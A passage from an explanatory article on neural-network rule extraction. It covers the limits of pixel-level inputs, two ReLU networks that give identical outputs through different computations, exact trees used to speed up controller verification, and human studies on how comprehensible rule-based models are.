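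The rules can instead take a few past inputs as well as the current one. This works when the controller needs only recent history, but the pump may have started an hour ago, before the earliest of those inputs. Each added time step also brings another full set of inputs, which makes the box bound more severe.

### Inputs that mean little on their own

Readers can understand a rule only if they can interpret its conditions. They can interpret "temperature below 20", but usually not "the pixel in row 80, column 41 is brighter than 0.5". Shifting the image by one pixel can also change whether the pixel condition holds, even though the scene is the same.

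Simple relationships also take many rules to express when the inputs are single pixels. Suppose a ball and a paddle can each be in any of 100 rows of a screen. The ball is higher than the paddle in 4,950 of the 10,000 combinations, so a list whose rules each name one ball row and one paddle row needs 4,950 rules to cover them. If the inputs are the two heights instead, one oblique condition is enough.

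Bastani and colleagues avoided this by giving their Atari tree measurements such as the ball's position. In a real system, another network might have to supply these measurements, and the rules would then describe how the controller uses them but not how that network gets them from the image. Compressing the image automatically doesn't solve this, because the resulting features can be unnamed, as they were in the SILVER trees.

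Monke and colleagues report that even their exact algorithm can still become too slow or need too much memory on image tasks. El Mekkaoui and colleagues conclude from their review that most rule extraction methods suit shallow networks, and that only recent work addresses deep ones.

### The same outputs from different computations

Even a perfect rule list describes only what the network outputs. Suppose two networks each read the pressures a and b in two tanks, which are never negative, and output the higher one. Each network has two ReLU units and adds up their values:

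- Network A calculates a and max(0, b − a).
- Network B calculates b and max(0, a − b).

| Pressures | Units of network A | Units of network B | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 3, b = 5 | 3 and 2 | 5 and 0 | 5 |
| a = 6, b = 1 | 6 and 0 | 1 and 5 | 6 |

The two networks agree on every possible input, so no query can tell them apart. Pedagogical extraction gives the same rules for both:

```
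if a is greater than b   then a
otherwise                b
```

These rules don't predict what happens when someone changes the network. Removing the second unit makes network A output a and network B output b. Further training could also change the two networks in different ways. Anyone who wants to edit a network, or find out what its units represent, has to examine the units.

*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) shows that for any finite set of inputs with chosen outputs, some ReLU network produces exactly those outputs. A finite set of query results therefore never identifies a single network. For any given set of rules, some ReLU network also obeys them under certain conditions, including a gap between the regions that the rules cover.

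An exact tree derived from the weights has a milder form of the same limitation. The network calculates all the units in a layer together, while the tree tests one condition after another. Monke and colleagues use this difference to check whether a method for rating the importance of inputs gives the same ratings for their tree and its network, which have identical outputs.

For many purposes, only the outputs matter. A doctor deciding whether to follow a recommendation needs to know how the recommendation depends on the patient's data, and an engineer who replaces a controller with rules no longer needs the controller's units.

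In an example from safety checking, Chang and colleagues wanted to prove that a controller drives the car in Mountain Car to the top of the hill within a set number of steps. They converted networks into exact trees, all in under a minute, and gave the trees to a solver instead of the networks. This made the proofs up to 21 times faster on Mountain Car and up to twice as fast on cart-pole. Because the trees are exact, the proofs also hold for the networks, so the networks can stay in control. This is useful because a tree takes longer to choose an action as the number of layers in the original network grows.

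The networks in this test were small, with two hidden layers of 32 units at most, and the method is less promising for larger problems. The tree's size grows as a power of the layer width, but the exponent rises with the number of inputs and layers. The trees for cart-pole, which has four inputs, grew faster than those for Mountain Car, which has two.

The argument that only behaviour matters is strongest when the surrogate is exact. With a fitted surrogate, someone who cares only about outputs may still have to examine the weights. The previous section described a network that behaved normally except in a gap 0.001 wide, which random queries would probably miss. Examining the weights can reveal such a gap because they determine where each unit switches.

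### How many rules a person can use

The limits described so far would matter less if people could read thousands of rules. Researchers usually judge readability by size. El Mekkaoui and colleagues, for example, define it by the number of rules and the number of conditions in each, and ORCAID's size measure is based on the same idea. Testing whether size predicts understanding requires experiments with people.

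*An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule Based Predictive Models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared how well participants solved problems using decision tables, binary trees, ordinary rules or oblique rules. A decision table sets out every combination of conditions in a grid, with the outcome for each. Participants were most accurate, fastest and most confident with decision tables, which they also preferred. Larger models led to more errors, slower answers and less confidence.

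The form of the rules matters as well as their number. A tree, a rule list and a table can contain the same information, so converting a surrogate into a table may make it easier to use without losing fidelity. But a table grows quickly with the number of conditions, so this works only for small surrogates.

Some kinds of complexity are harder for readers than others. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) varied the rules that participants had to apply, and found that introducing newly defined concepts affected performance more than repeating the same variables did. Surrogates that shorten their rules by naming weighted sums may therefore be harder to understand than their length suggests. REFANN's processor rules, for example, are short because they define a score first, and a reader has to learn what that score means.

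In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) showed participants linear models that predicted apartment prices from either two or eight features. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. Those who saw a two-feature formula were better at predicting the model's output, but no better at following the model when it would have helped them. Participants who could see the formula were also worse at noticing when the model made a large mistake. The researchers suspect that the extra information overloaded them.

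In these experiments, as in the SILVER study, participants worked with a readable model and did not have to predict the behaviour of a separate network. Asking people to predict the network's output from surrogates of different sizes would show which size works best. An intermediate size could well be best, since adding rules makes the surrogate more faithful but harder to apply.
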